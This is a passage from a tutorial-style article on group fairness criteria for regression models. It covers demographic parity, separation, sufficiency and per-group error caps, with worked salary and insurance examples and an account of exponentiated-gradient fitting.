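# Group fairness in regression with a continuous response: error caps, penalties, dependence constraints and recalibration

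## Why a continuous response needs its own methods

Regression predicts a number, such as next year's insurance claims, a student's grade average or the salary an applicant can expect. Group fairness in regression requires these predictions to treat groups of people, such as women and men, alike in some measurable respect. Most methods for group fairness come from classification with a yes-or-no output, and Caton and Haas (2020) observed in their survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* that most of the literature deals with that case. They also point out that much of the earliest fairness research, on the testing of university and job applicants in the 1960s and 1970s, concerned a continuous outcome.

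### The setting

The training data contain features X, a response Y and a protected attribute A for every person. The features are the information the model may use, such as education, postcode or driving record. The response is the number to predict. The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as gender or race, that defines the groups. A predictor is a function f that turns features into a number, f(X).

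To fit a predictor, the analyst picks a loss ℓ(Y, f(X)), which puts a price on each miss, and searches some class of functions (all linear ones, say) for the member with the smallest average loss over the n people in the data:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ))

The usual loss in regression is the squared error (Y − f(X))², and its average is the mean squared error, or MSE. If f can be any function, the expected MSE is lowest when f(X) is the conditional mean E[Y | X], the average response among people with the same features. Whether to include A in X is a separate and often legal decision.

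Continuous predictions are common where a person, rather than a program, makes the final decision. Practitioners often resist tools that give only a yes or no because these limit their autonomy, whereas a score allows them to use their judgment. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, mention tools that estimate first-year college grades, success on the job and the risk of loan default. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, used data on violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities and on prison sentence lengths. More recently, Sorokovikova (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found pronounced bias in language models' advice on salary negotiation.

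### Leaving the attribute out

Deleting A from the features is the simplest remedy, but it does not remove group differences, because other features carry much of the same information. Caton and Haas list occupation, income and working hours as possible proxies for gender, and postcode as one for race. The law sometimes requires the deletion; insurers in the European Union, for example, may not use gender to set premiums.

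Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, show exactly how the attribute gets back in. The best predictor without A is an average of the best predictors with A:

E[Y | X = x] = Σₐ P(A = a | X = x) · E[Y | X = x, A = a]

The problem comes from the weights P(A = a | X = x), each of which is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group a. A model that fits well therefore in effect predicts the group, even without the attribute as an input.

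Suppose expected claims are 400 for everyone in one group and 600 for everyone in the other, and the model predicts claims from district alone. In the north, 90% of drivers belong to the costlier group; in the south, 10% do. The premium is then 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 400 = 580 in the north and 420 in the south, although the district itself has no effect on claims. If the districts are the same size, the costlier group pays 564 on average and the other group 436. Deleting the attribute has reduced the gap from 200 to 128, but some drivers now pay for the other group's higher claims. A driver from the cheaper group who lives in the north pays 580 instead of 400.

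In a linear model the same thing happens to the coefficients. Let salary equal b₀ + b₁x + βs plus noise, where x is years of education and s is 1 for members of a group that employers underpay, so that β is negative. An analyst who leaves s out and fits salary on x alone gets, in a large sample, a slope of

b₁ + β · Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

If the underpaid group also has less schooling, the covariance is negative too, so the extra term is positive. The fitted model then overstates the value of education, because low schooling partly indicates group membership. There is no distortion only when β or the covariance is zero.

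Even then the groups' predictions may differ. If β is zero and one group has less schooling, its predicted salaries are lower on average, even though the attribute is not being inferred. Lindholm and colleagues do not count this as indirect discrimination, a term they reserve for the effect of inferring the attribute. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example where the features depend on the attribute, yet the price is the same with or without it. That price involves no indirect discrimination under their narrow definition, but the groups' predictions could still differ, and group fairness rules compare those predictions.

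Motor insurance in England and Wales shows how large such differences can be. Insurers told the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, that they do not collect data on ethnicity or use it in pricing. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues matched 6.1 million policies to census figures for small neighbourhoods. Average premiums rose with the share of residents from minority ethnic backgrounds. They were £356 in Ipswich, where the share is 6%, and £627 in Luton, where it is 43%. Adjusting for expected claims costs, age, type of area and policy details reduced a difference of almost £300 for Luton to £28.

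Most of the gap is associated with differences in risk as the insurers estimate it. But the expected claims cost comes from the insurers' own models, so if those models infer ethnicity, the adjusted figure would not show the effect. The regulator's staff compared expected with actual claims and found that the two broadly moved together, though 53% of the values for actual claims were missing or zero. The study also has data only on the ethnic make-up of each neighbourhood, not on the ethnicity of individual policyholders.

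A decision maker can also deliberately use other variables to reproduce the effect of the attribute A. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of redlining, where a decision maker disadvantages a racial group through location. So the analyst needs a condition on the predictions themselves, and must know A for at least some of the data to check it.

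### One comparison becomes a continuum

Most fairness conditions used for regression are adapted from classification formulas, as *FairReweighing* (2025) notes. The definitions carry over to a continuous response, but they are harder to check and enforce.

Take demographic parity, the condition that the prediction is statistically independent of the protected attribute. When a bank's model outputs only "approve" or "refuse" and there are two groups, this is a single equation: the approval rates must match. For a prediction that can be any number, Agarwal and colleagues write it as

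P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ z) for every group a and every threshold z

That is one constraint per threshold, and there are uncountably many thresholds. A sample of n people has at most n distinct predictions, so it requires only finitely many comparisons, but the number grows with the sample, and the condition is also meant to hold for people outside it.

Parity at every threshold is desirable because the person who fits a score often does not know which threshold its users will choose. Parity at one threshold does not guarantee parity at the others, but if it holds at all of them, any yes-or-no rule that cuts the score at some point also satisfies parity.

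Demographic parity constrains predictions across the whole range of the response, including parts that nobody cares about. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) consider parity natural in classification but typically too restrictive in regression. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, also relax the condition, requiring parity only within a tolerance.

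Fitting also gets harder. Least squares for a linear model is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. But the share of a group with predictions above a threshold stays flat as the coefficients change, then jumps when one person's prediction crosses the threshold. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) points out that the parity constraint, when computed from data, typically makes the problem non-convex.

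### Each true value may occur only once

Other criteria compare people whose true responses are the same. This is easy in classification. With loans, for example, the analyst compares the groups' approval rates among borrowers who repaid, and then among those who defaulted. Only these two comparisons are needed, and each can include thousands of people.

The regression form, separation, requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true response. This involves a comparison for every threshold and every value of Y. Each true value may also appear only once in the data, as Berk and colleagues observe. If only one person earned 41,300, the groups cannot be compared at that income. More data does not solve this problem when the response is truly continuous.

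Any check therefore has to group people with similar responses, and the analyst has to decide how similar they must be. Suppose an analyst puts everyone who earned between 40,000 and 50,000 into one bin, where one group's incomes are mostly near 41,000 and the other's near 49,000. A perfect predictor, with f(X) = Y for everybody, satisfies separation exactly, but it looks unfair in this bin because its average predictions for the two groups differ by about 8,000. Narrower bins reduce this error but contain fewer people.

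Smoother estimates avoid sharp cutoffs between bins, but they also depend on modelling choices. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) calls exact fairness measurement intractable when predictions and responses are continuous. It cites earlier work in which different estimators of the same criterion sometimes led to different conclusions about which of several models was fairer.

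Some quantities are easier to compare across groups. The average prediction or average loss in each group is a single number whether the response is binary or continuous. But averages leave out a lot, as a small example shows.

### A running example

Eight people belong to two equal groups, and a fitted model predicts their salaries, in thousands:

- group A: 20, 30, 40, 50
- group B: 30, 50, 60, 80

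(The "A" in "group A" is only a label; in formulas, A alone still means the protected attribute.) To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat these eight as the whole population, so there is no sampling error.

The **mean gap** is the difference between the groups' average predictions. Group A averages 35 and group B averages 55, so the mean gap is 20.

The **KS distance**, short for Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, compares whole distributions. Write Fₐ(t) for the share of group a whose prediction is t or less. Then

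KS = the largest value of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| over all thresholds t

It runs from 0, which means demographic parity, to 1, where the groups do not overlap at all. At a threshold of 40, three of the four people in group A are at or below the line and one of the four in group B is, a difference of 0.5. No other threshold gives a larger one, so the KS distance is 0.5. (Agarwal and colleagues measure each group against the whole population instead. With two equal groups that halves the figure, to 0.25 here.)

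If the top salary in group B were 800 instead of 80, the mean gap would rise from 20 to 200, but the KS distance would stay at 0.5 because it depends only on how many people in each group fall on each side of a given salary.

Suppose the analyst wants equal means and simply adds 10 to every prediction in group A and subtracts 10 from every prediction in group B.

- group A: 30, 40, 50, 60
- group B: 20, 40, 50, 70

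Both groups average 45, and the mean gap is 0. The shares at or below each threshold are as follows.

| Threshold | A before | B before | Difference | A after | B after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
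| 70 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The KS distance has fallen only to 0.25, not to 0, because adding a constant does not change the spread. Group B's salaries were more spread out to begin with, and both the highest and the lowest predictions belong to that group. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) makes the general point that equal means leave the other features of the distribution unconstrained.

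A fairly careful audit could miss this, since the medians are also equal, at 45. In a check borrowed from classification, with a cut-off at 45, half of each group would be above the cut-off and the model would pass. It would also pass with cut-offs at 35 and 55. But an employer who shortlists everyone with a prediction above 65 takes one person from group B and nobody from group A, and a programme for people predicted to earn less than 25 also reaches only group B.

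### Where a method can act

A method that acts during fitting, which the literature calls in-processing, puts a fairness term or constraint into the minimisation, so that the fitted model itself comes out different. A method that acts on the finished predictions, known as post-processing and here also as recalibration, leaves the fitted model alone and changes the numbers it puts out. (Some methods, *FairReweighing* among them, instead alter or reweight the training data beforehand.)

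The choice between in-processing and post-processing depends partly on access. In-processing needs control over the fitting procedure, as Caton and Haas note, whereas post-processing needs only the predictions and the protected attribute, so it also works on a purchased model whose supplier keeps its workings secret. The shift of the two means is the crudest kind of post-processing, and it depends on each person's group label. Of two people who both had a prediction of 50 before the shift, the one in group A has 60 afterwards and the one in group B has 40.

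## Choosing what should be equal across groups

The fairness criterion has to be chosen before the method, because most methods can enforce only one or two criteria. Colorado and New York drafted rules that require insurers to test whether external consumer data act as a proxy for a protected class, but according to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, neither draft defines fairness. One insurer might compare average premiums across groups while another compares the claims of customers who pay the same premium, and the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same prices.

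Most criteria also use the recorded response, so the running example needs recorded salaries (in thousands, listed in the same order as the predictions):

| | Predictions | Recorded salaries | Errors, f(X) − Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 22, 28, 42, 48 | −2, 2, −2, 2 |
| Group B | 30, 50, 60, 80 | 20, 60, 50, 90 | 10, −10, 10, −10 |

In the formulas below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and a vertical bar means "given".

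### Equal predictions

**Mean parity** requires the same average prediction in every group:

E[f(X) | A = a] = E[f(X)] for every group a

Women and men would then have the same average predicted salary, or pay the same average premium. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, call this condition demographic parity and measure it by the ratio of the groups' average premiums, which is 35/55, or 0.64, in the running example. This condition is easy to compute and explain, but it ignores differences in spread, as the shift of the two means showed.

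**Demographic parity** in the full sense covers the whole distribution:

f(X) ⊥ A

The main attraction of demographic parity is that it extends to every later cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues connect this criterion with the American "four-fifths rule" for hiring, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. Demographic parity also needs no recorded responses, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) stresses this advantage because reliable responses are often scarce.

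The main objection to demographic parity is that a perfect predictor violates it whenever the groups' true responses are distributed differently. In the running example, perfect predictions would average 35 for one group and 55 for the other. Shifting both averages to 45 achieves only mean parity, a weaker requirement, yet raises the MSE from 52 to 152.

In insurance, parity means that lower-risk customers subsidise higher-risk ones. Boonen and colleagues warn of adverse selection, where customers who overpay leave and the remaining pool becomes more expensive to insure. Some countries want the subsidy anyway. Irish private health insurers, for example, charge uniform premiums within each plan regardless of health, supported by a risk equalisation scheme.

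Parity also permits carelessness towards one group. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes an employer who selects men carefully and women at random. The selection rates match, but the women chosen will tend to perform worse, and the employer can later cite their poor track record. An employer can also select badly from one group without meaning to. In an example from *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), one culture steers its most talented students into engineering and another into finance. An organisation that looks for talent among economists picks the wrong people from the first culture, even if it takes equal shares from both.

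Conditional parity is a compromise that compares only people who are alike on a list of permitted variables, and the difficult part is justifying that list. Boonen and colleagues define it for average premiums. With an empty list it equals mean parity, and with every non-protected feature on the list it amounts to leaving the protected attribute out of the model.

### Equal predictions for the same response

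**Separation** compares people whose true responses are equal:

f(X) ⊥ A | Y

*FairReweighing* gives two reasons to prefer this criterion to demographic parity. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, and a model that predicts accurately for one group and at random for the other normally does not. The paper assumes that the recorded responses are accurate and fair, and leaves it to domain experts to judge whether they are.

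Separation suits salaries better than insurance premiums. An insurer records claims, but the usual justification for a higher premium is higher risk, meaning expected claims. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, point out that nobody can observe an individual's risk, even in hindsight. A reckless driver and a careful one may both go a year without a claim, and that is not a good reason to charge them the same. Baumann and Loi reject both separation and demographic parity for private insurance.

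### Equal responses for the same prediction

**Sufficiency** swaps the roles of prediction and response:

Y ⊥ A | f(X)

Drivers who pay £500 should then have the same distribution of claims in every group. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, work with a weaker version that compares only average claims. They combine it with the requirement that premiums cover claims, which gives a condition called multicalibration:

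E[Y | f(X) = p, A = a] = p for every premium p and group a

Everyone who pays £500 then costs £500 on average, whichever group they belong to.

The moral argument for sufficiency is that people who pay the same should get the same expected benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats it as indirect discrimination if clients who pay the same get less from their insurance because of their group. Baumann and Loi limit their case for sufficiency to private insurance in which people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. Their argument does not cover schemes meant to subsidise the poor or the sick.

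An accurate model gets close to multicalibration without any fairness term if it uses the attribute A. If f(X) = E[Y | X] and X includes A, then the people in group a with prediction p have an average response of exactly p. But a multicalibrated premium generally has to depend on A, as Denuit and colleagues acknowledge, so it conflicts with a legal ban on using the attribute. Sufficiency also does not limit how much more one group pays than another.

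The running example fails even the weaker version. The person in group A with a prediction of 30 earns 28, and the one in group B earns 20. At a prediction of 50, the salaries are 48 in group A and 60 in group B.

### Equal or limited errors

**Equal mean residuals** requires that the model not favour one group on average:

E[f(X) − Y | A = a] is the same for every group a

The running example passes because the errors average zero in both groups. The criterion is weak because large errors can cancel out, as they do in group B, where the errors are five times as large as in the other group.

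The idea goes back to the 1960s, when T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if predictions based on it were consistently too high or too low for a subgroup. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts that Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of such bias against black students. Later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted black students' college grades.

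Residuals are the natural quantity to compare across groups when predictions determine payments. Regulated health insurance markets in the United States adjust payments to insurers for each enrollee's expected cost. If the formula underpredicts costs for people with some condition, insurers lose money on them and have a reason to design plans that discourage them from enrolling. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, argue that equal predictions would be unfair here because many of the groups for which insurers are underpaid do cost more.

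They studied a random sample of 100,000 privately insured people and predicted their spending in 2016 from their age, sex and diagnoses in 2015. The protected group was the 13.8% with a mental health or substance use disorder, whose spending averaged $11,520 a year, against $5,880 for everyone else. Ordinary least squares underpredicted this group's spending by $1,872 per person and overpredicted everyone else's by $293.

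Zink and Rose then added a constraint that the group's average prediction must equal its average recorded spending. In cross-validation, the shortfall dropped to $46, and R², the share of variation the model explains, fell only from 12.9% to 12.4%. The coefficient for schizophrenia rose by 180%. A penalty on underprediction left a shortfall of $232 and an R² of 12.5%, but tripling the penalty weight led to overpayment for the group and cut R² to 9%.

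The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In simulations where the linear model had the wrong form, the same constraint often performed badly. In one set-up with samples of 1,000, R² fell from 56% to −34%, which is worse than predicting the overall average for everybody. Helping one protected group did not generally help or harm a second one.

**A cap on each group's error**, also called bounded group loss, limits the average loss:

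E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a

With squared error, group A has an average loss of 4 and group B has 100, so a cap of 50 would reject the model. Agarwal and colleagues prefer a cap to equal losses because equality can force the analyst to make predictions worse for the easier group. A cap is also a useful diagnostic. If no model can meet it for some group, the analyst needs more data on that group or more informative features. (The next section explains how to fit a model under such caps.)

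But squared error doesn't depend on whether a prediction is too high or too low. A model that overstates every salary in one group by 10 and understates every salary in the other by 10 has the same loss in both, though applicants would care which group they were in.

### Equal treatment in pairwise comparisons

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, start from the view that people want higher scores (or lower ones, if the score leads to a penalty), not just accurate ones. They draw two people, one from each group, and look at who gets the higher prediction. **Pairwise equal opportunity** requires the model to be right equally often whichever group the person with the higher response belongs to. For people i and j and groups a and b:

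P(f(Xᵢ) > f(Xⱼ) | Yᵢ > Yⱼ, i in a, j in b) is the same for every ordered pair of different groups (a, b)

In the running example, the person from group B earns more in 12 of the cross-group pairs, and the model orders 11 of them correctly. In the other four pairs the person from group A earns more, and the model orders only two correctly, counting a tie as a failure. Mean residuals do not reveal this problem.

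This criterion only needs one response to be larger than another, so it still works when no value occurs twice. It also extends to a continuous attribute such as age, where accuracy must be the same whether the older or the younger person has the higher response.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the criterion on two datasets, holding out a quarter of each for the final test. The first had 27,234 law students, with undergraduate grade average as the response and gender as the attribute. The second, which Berk and colleagues also used, covered crime in American communities, with the percentage of black residents as a continuous attribute. The violation is the difference between the two accuracies.

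| Data | MSE, unconstrained | Violation | MSE, constrained | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 0.142 | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.02 |
| Communities | 0.021 | 0.33 | 0.028 | 0.03 |

Making the model fair barely raised the MSE for the students but raised it by a third for the communities. Even the fair law school model ordered only two thirds of cross-group pairs correctly.

A pairwise form of parity ignores the responses and requires each group to have the higher prediction equally often in cross-group pairs. It is weaker than demographic parity. After the shift of the two means in the previous section, each group has the higher prediction in 7 of the 16 pairs and two are ties, but the KS distance is still 0.25. Pairwise criteria depend only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every premium would not affect them. They therefore suit shortlists better than prices.

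### When the recorded response is itself biased

Suppose employers have underpaid group A for years. A model that exactly reproduces every recorded salary satisfies separation, sufficiency, equal residuals, any error cap and pairwise equal opportunity. But it also predicts too low a salary for the next applicant from group A, because the recorded salaries were too low.

The best argument for demographic parity is that the recorded outcome may itself be biased. The argument is an old one. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Thorndike, an early writer on test fairness, who complained that the discussion treated the recorded outcome as a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) likewise assumes that historical bias has corrupted the responses, so it does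 not necessarily treat predictive accuracy as the gold standard.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish two sources of group differences. With measurement bias, the groups may be equally able, but a record such as a CV understates one group's ability. With what they call life's bias, the record is right about people's present abilities, but people with the same potential had unequal schools, money or connections. They conclude that the justice of the differences is not enough to decide whether to enforce parity, and they give two counterexamples to the natural rule of enforcing it exactly when the differences come from measurement error or unjust disparities. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) adds the condition that parity must at least not harm the disadvantaged group.

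But parity requires the same correction however large the bias is. If the salaries in group A should have been 10 higher, fair predictions would average 45 and 55, and parity would overcorrect. If they should have been 30 higher, parity would leave a third of the underpayment uncorrected. An analyst who can estimate the bias does better to correct the responses before fitting the model. Zink and Rose cite a study that did this by moving funds towards underpaid groups in the spending data, because recorded spending can reflect what insurers chose to cover as well as what patients needed.

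Parity is most convincing when the whole gap between groups is plausibly an artefact or an injustice that the decision should offset. It is least convincing when the response measures a need. For example, equalising predicted spending across groups would take money away from people with mental illness.

### Which criteria can hold together

Demographic parity and sufficiency cannot both hold if the groups' responses are distributed differently. To see why, split the response distribution in group a according to the prediction:

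P(Y ≤ y | A = a) = E[ P(Y ≤ y | f(X), A = a) | A = a ]

Under sufficiency, the inner probability depends only on the prediction, so call it g(f(X)):

P(Y ≤ y | A = a) = E[ g(f(X)) | A = a ]

Under demographic parity, f(X) has the same distribution in every group, so the right-hand side is the same for every a. The left-hand side must then also be the same for every a, at every y, so the groups have the same response distribution, which contradicts the assumption.

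A multicalibrated model's average prediction for each group equals that group's average response, so the groups' average predictions in the running example must differ by exactly 20, even if the parity requirement is weakened.

del Barrio and colleagues also state that parity and separation exclude each other when the response is related to both the group and the prediction. This is true for a yes-or-no response, but a continuous one allows exceptions. No recorded salary in the running example occurs in both groups, so there is nobody to compare and every predictor satisfies separation, including informative ones that satisfy parity. Separation and sufficiency are normally incompatible too when response distributions differ, but a perfect predictor satisfies both.

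Hutchinson and Mitchell describe how Darlington compared such criteria in 1971 using correlations. Suppose the attribute, prediction and response are jointly normal, and the response has a correlation of 0.2 with the attribute and 0.5 with the prediction. Demographic parity then requires a correlation of 0 between attribute and prediction, separation requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and sufficiency requires 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If better data make the predictions more accurate, the values for separation and sufficiency both approach 0.2, but parity still requires 0.

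### From purpose to method

| Purpose | Criterion | Eligible methods |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average pay or premiums | Mean parity | Shifting the group means; penalties or constraints in linear models |
| Equal selection at any later cut-off | Demographic parity | Kernel and maximal-correlation penalties; rank matching; recalibration in bins for chosen cut-offs |
| Equal predictions for equal, trusted responses | Separation | Penalties on conditional dependence; reweighting the training data |
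| Equal expected benefit for equal premiums | Sufficiency or multicalibration | Calibration within each group |
| No group underpaid on average | Equal mean residuals | Penalties or constraints in linear models |
| Acceptable accuracy for every group | Cap on each group's error | Refitting with more weight on the groups above the cap |
| Fair ordering of candidates | Pairwise equal opportunity | Fitting under constraints on pairs |

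## Capping the prediction error of each group

A model can predict well on average and still predict poorly for a small group, because a small group contributes little to the average loss. Bounded group loss guards against this. Agarwal and colleagues fit a model under it by minimising the overall loss subject to a cap ζₐ on the loss in each group a. The caps may differ between groups.

### An example with a single constant

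Suppose group A is 80% of the population and has a mean response of 10, while group B is the other 20% and has a mean of 20. The variance within each group is 4. The model has no features, so it predicts the same constant c for everyone. With squared error, each group's loss is its variance plus the squared distance between c and its mean:

loss in group A = 4 + (c − 10)², loss in group B = 4 + (20 − c)²

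Without a cap, the best constant is the overall mean, 12. With a cap of 40, (20 − c)² can be at most 36, so c must be at least 14. The table gives the best constant for several caps.

| Cap | Constant | Loss in A | Loss in B | Overall loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 8 | 68 | 20 | 0 |
| 53 | 13 | 13 | 53 | 21 | 1/7 |
| 40 | 14 | 20 | 40 | 24 | 1/3 |
| 29 | 15 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 3/5 |

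The multiplier measures how fast the overall loss falls as the cap is loosened. Adding the cap to the objective with a weight λ gives overall loss + λ × (loss in group B − 40), and the multiplier is the λ at which 14 minimises this sum. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8 × 4 = (0.2 + λ) × 6, so λ = 1/3. Raising the cap from 40 to 41 would therefore lower the overall loss by about a third. The multiplier grows as the cap gets tighter. Lowering the cap from 68 to 53 adds 1 to the overall loss, but lowering it from 40 to 29 adds 5.

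No constant prediction meets a cap below 29, because moving away from 15 raises one group's loss. But if the analyst finds a feature that distinguishes the groups, the model can predict 10 for one and 20 for the other, and both losses drop to 4.

In the running example, fitting a straight-line correction to group B's four predictions alone reduces the group's loss from 100 to 69 at best. Meeting a cap of 50 would require a better feature or a more flexible correction.

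### Fitting as a two-player game

With real features there is no formula for the answer, so Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game over the quantity

L(f, λ) = overall loss + Σₐ λₐ × (loss in group a − ζₐ)

One player chooses the model f to minimize L, and the other chooses the multipliers λₐ to maximize it. The multipliers must be nonnegative and sum to at most a ceiling M. If a group's error is over its cap, the second player can increase L by raising that group's multiplier, which gives the group's errors more weight when the first player chooses f.

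Each group has a running score θₐ, which starts at 0. A round then goes as follows.

1. Turn the scores into multipliers: λₐ = M · exp(θₐ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)), where the sum runs over all groups.
2. Refit the model by ordinary weighted regression, giving each person in group a the weight 1/n + λₐ/nₐ, where nₐ is the size of the group.
3. Add η × (loss in group a − ζₐ) to each score, where η is a small step size.
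4. Average all the models and all the multipliers so far, and stop if neither player could improve on these averages by more than a small tolerance.

Steps 1 and 3 together are called exponentiated gradient, because the scores add up the violations and the multipliers depend on their exponentials.

In the single-constant example with a cap of 40, M = 1 and η = 0.05, both multipliers start at 1/3, which gives a weighted mean of 13.2. Group B's loss is then 50.2, above the cap, and group A's is 14.2, well below it. The update raises group B's multiplier to 0.57 and cuts group A's to 0.09. The next refit gives 14.6, which is above the solution of 14, and later rounds move back towards it. At the solution, λ is 0 for group A and 1/3 for group B, so each person in group B counts 2⅔ times as much as a person in group A.

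Only step 2 takes much computation. It is an ordinary weighted regression with no fairness constraint, so any regression method that accepts weights will work. The attribute is needed to set the weights but doesn't have to be an input to the model, so an insurer that is not allowed to price on gender can still use the method, provided it may use gender during fitting.

The result is a randomised predictor, which draws one of the fitted models at random for each prediction. Randomisation is needed because single rounds overshoot and the guarantee holds only for the average of the rounds. But two applicants with identical features could get different predicted salaries, which is hard to defend. With squared error, an analyst can avoid this by outputting the average of the models' predictions. Because the loss is convex, the average prediction has a loss no higher than the average of the models'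 losses in every group, so it stays within the same caps. For linear models, this average is itself a single linear model.

### The guarantee and the infeasibility check

The guarantee assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so the analyst has to rescale the response first, and the caps with it. The algorithm also loosens each cap slightly in the sample to allow for sampling error. With high probability, one of two things then happens:

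- The algorithm returns a predictor whose overall loss is close to that of the best predictor satisfying the caps. The error in this comparison shrinks with the total sample size n, at best like 1/√n. Each group's loss may exceed its cap by an amount that shrinks in the same way with the group's own size nₐ.
- The algorithm returns nothing, and no predictor in the class satisfies the caps.

The dependence on nₐ matters most for small groups. If a dataset has 100,000 people but only 400 in the smallest group, those 400 determine how well the analyst can enforce that group's cap.

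The algorithm reaches the second outcome by comparing each group's loss with its cap after the game converges. It rejects the predictor if any group's loss exceeds its cap by more than a small tolerance. An empty result means that the caps are infeasible, but if they are only slightly too tight, the algorithm may still return a predictor whose group losses slightly exceed them.

### Caps compared with equal errors

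Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) study the tightest possible common cap in *Minimax Group Fairness*. Their minimax model minimises the largest group loss, and this minimum is 29 in the single-constant example. They use a similar game, in which each group's weight starts at the group's share and grows exponentially with its loss. They also consider a looser cap, where they pick the model with the lowest overall loss among those that meet it.

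A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model in the same class whose group losses are equal. If every group has loss g under the equal-loss model, the minimax model's largest group loss is at most g, so no group has a loss above g under the minimax model. *M²FGB* (2025), which adds the largest group loss to the objective of gradient-boosted trees, proves the same result.

When one group is harder to predict, requiring equal errors can make predictions worse for the other group without helping anyone. Suppose the model's features identify the group, and the variance of the response given those features is 4 in group A and 25 in group B. The lowest possible mean squared errors are then 4 and 25. To equalise them, the analyst would have to worsen group A's predictions, for example by shifting each one up or down by 4.6. A cap of 30 on each group's error would allow the best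 model to be used unchanged.

A cap can still raise the better-served group's loss. In the table above, where the two groups had to share one constant, tightening the cap to 40 raised group A's loss from 8 to 20 and cut group B's by 28.

Caps also have a computational advantage over equality constraints. The multiplier on a cap is never negative, so the weights stay positive and weighted least squares remains a convex problem. An equality constraint may need a negative multiplier, and the squared error is no longer convex when weights are negative. Diana and colleagues could therefore compare the two approaches in linear regression only on data where the weights stayed positive.

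Fitting a separate model for each group also minimises every group's loss, but it requires knowing each person's group at prediction time, and the groups cannot overlap. The reweighting approach can protect overlapping groups, such as women, older people and older women, at the same time.

### Choosing the cap

Diana and colleagues find the useful range of caps by fitting two models. The largest group loss of the minimax model is the lowest feasible common cap. The largest group loss of the unconstrained model is the highest cap worth considering, because a higher one wouldn't change the fit. In the single-constant example, the range is 29 to 68. The analyst can then fit models with several caps in between and see how much each cap raises the overall loss.

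A common cap works badly when the groups differ in noise, meaning the variation that no model can predict from the features. If the noise is 4 in group A and 25 in group B, a cap of 30 is strict for group B but lets group A's loss rise to more than seven times its minimum. Noise also distorts the minimax solution. If the model is again one constant, the value that minimises the largest loss is 16.05, up from 15 when the variances were equal, and both groups have a loss of 40.6. The extra noise in group B moves the constant towards that group's mean, although no constant can reduce that noise.

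Setting a separate cap for each group deals with this. The analyst estimates the lowest achievable loss for each group, for instance by fitting a model to that group alone and testing it on held-out data, and adds a tolerance. With a 10% tolerance, the caps here would be 4.4 and 27.5. If a group is small, a model fitted to it alone predicts badly, which makes the group look noisier than it is and the cap too lenient to protect it.

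Other objectives include the correction. Minimax regret minimises the largest gap between a group's loss and the best loss achievable for that group. In the noisy example it gives 15, with a gap of 25 for both groups. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) points out that regret compares groups in absolute units, and proposes maximising the worst-off group's relative improvement over a baseline instead.

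### Predictions can still differ between groups

A cap limits each group's error but does not restrict which group gets the higher predictions. In the single-constant example, the model that predicts 10 for everyone in group A and 20 for everyone in group B has the lowest possible losses, 4 for each group, but its KS distance is 1. The single-constant model has a KS distance of 0 and much larger errors. In the running example, the straight-line correction for group B leaves the mean gap at 20 and the KS distance at 0.5.

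Tight caps can even rule out demographic parity. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, prove that for two groups

loss in group A + loss in group B ≥ ½ × (W_Y − W_f)² whenever W_Y is larger than W_f

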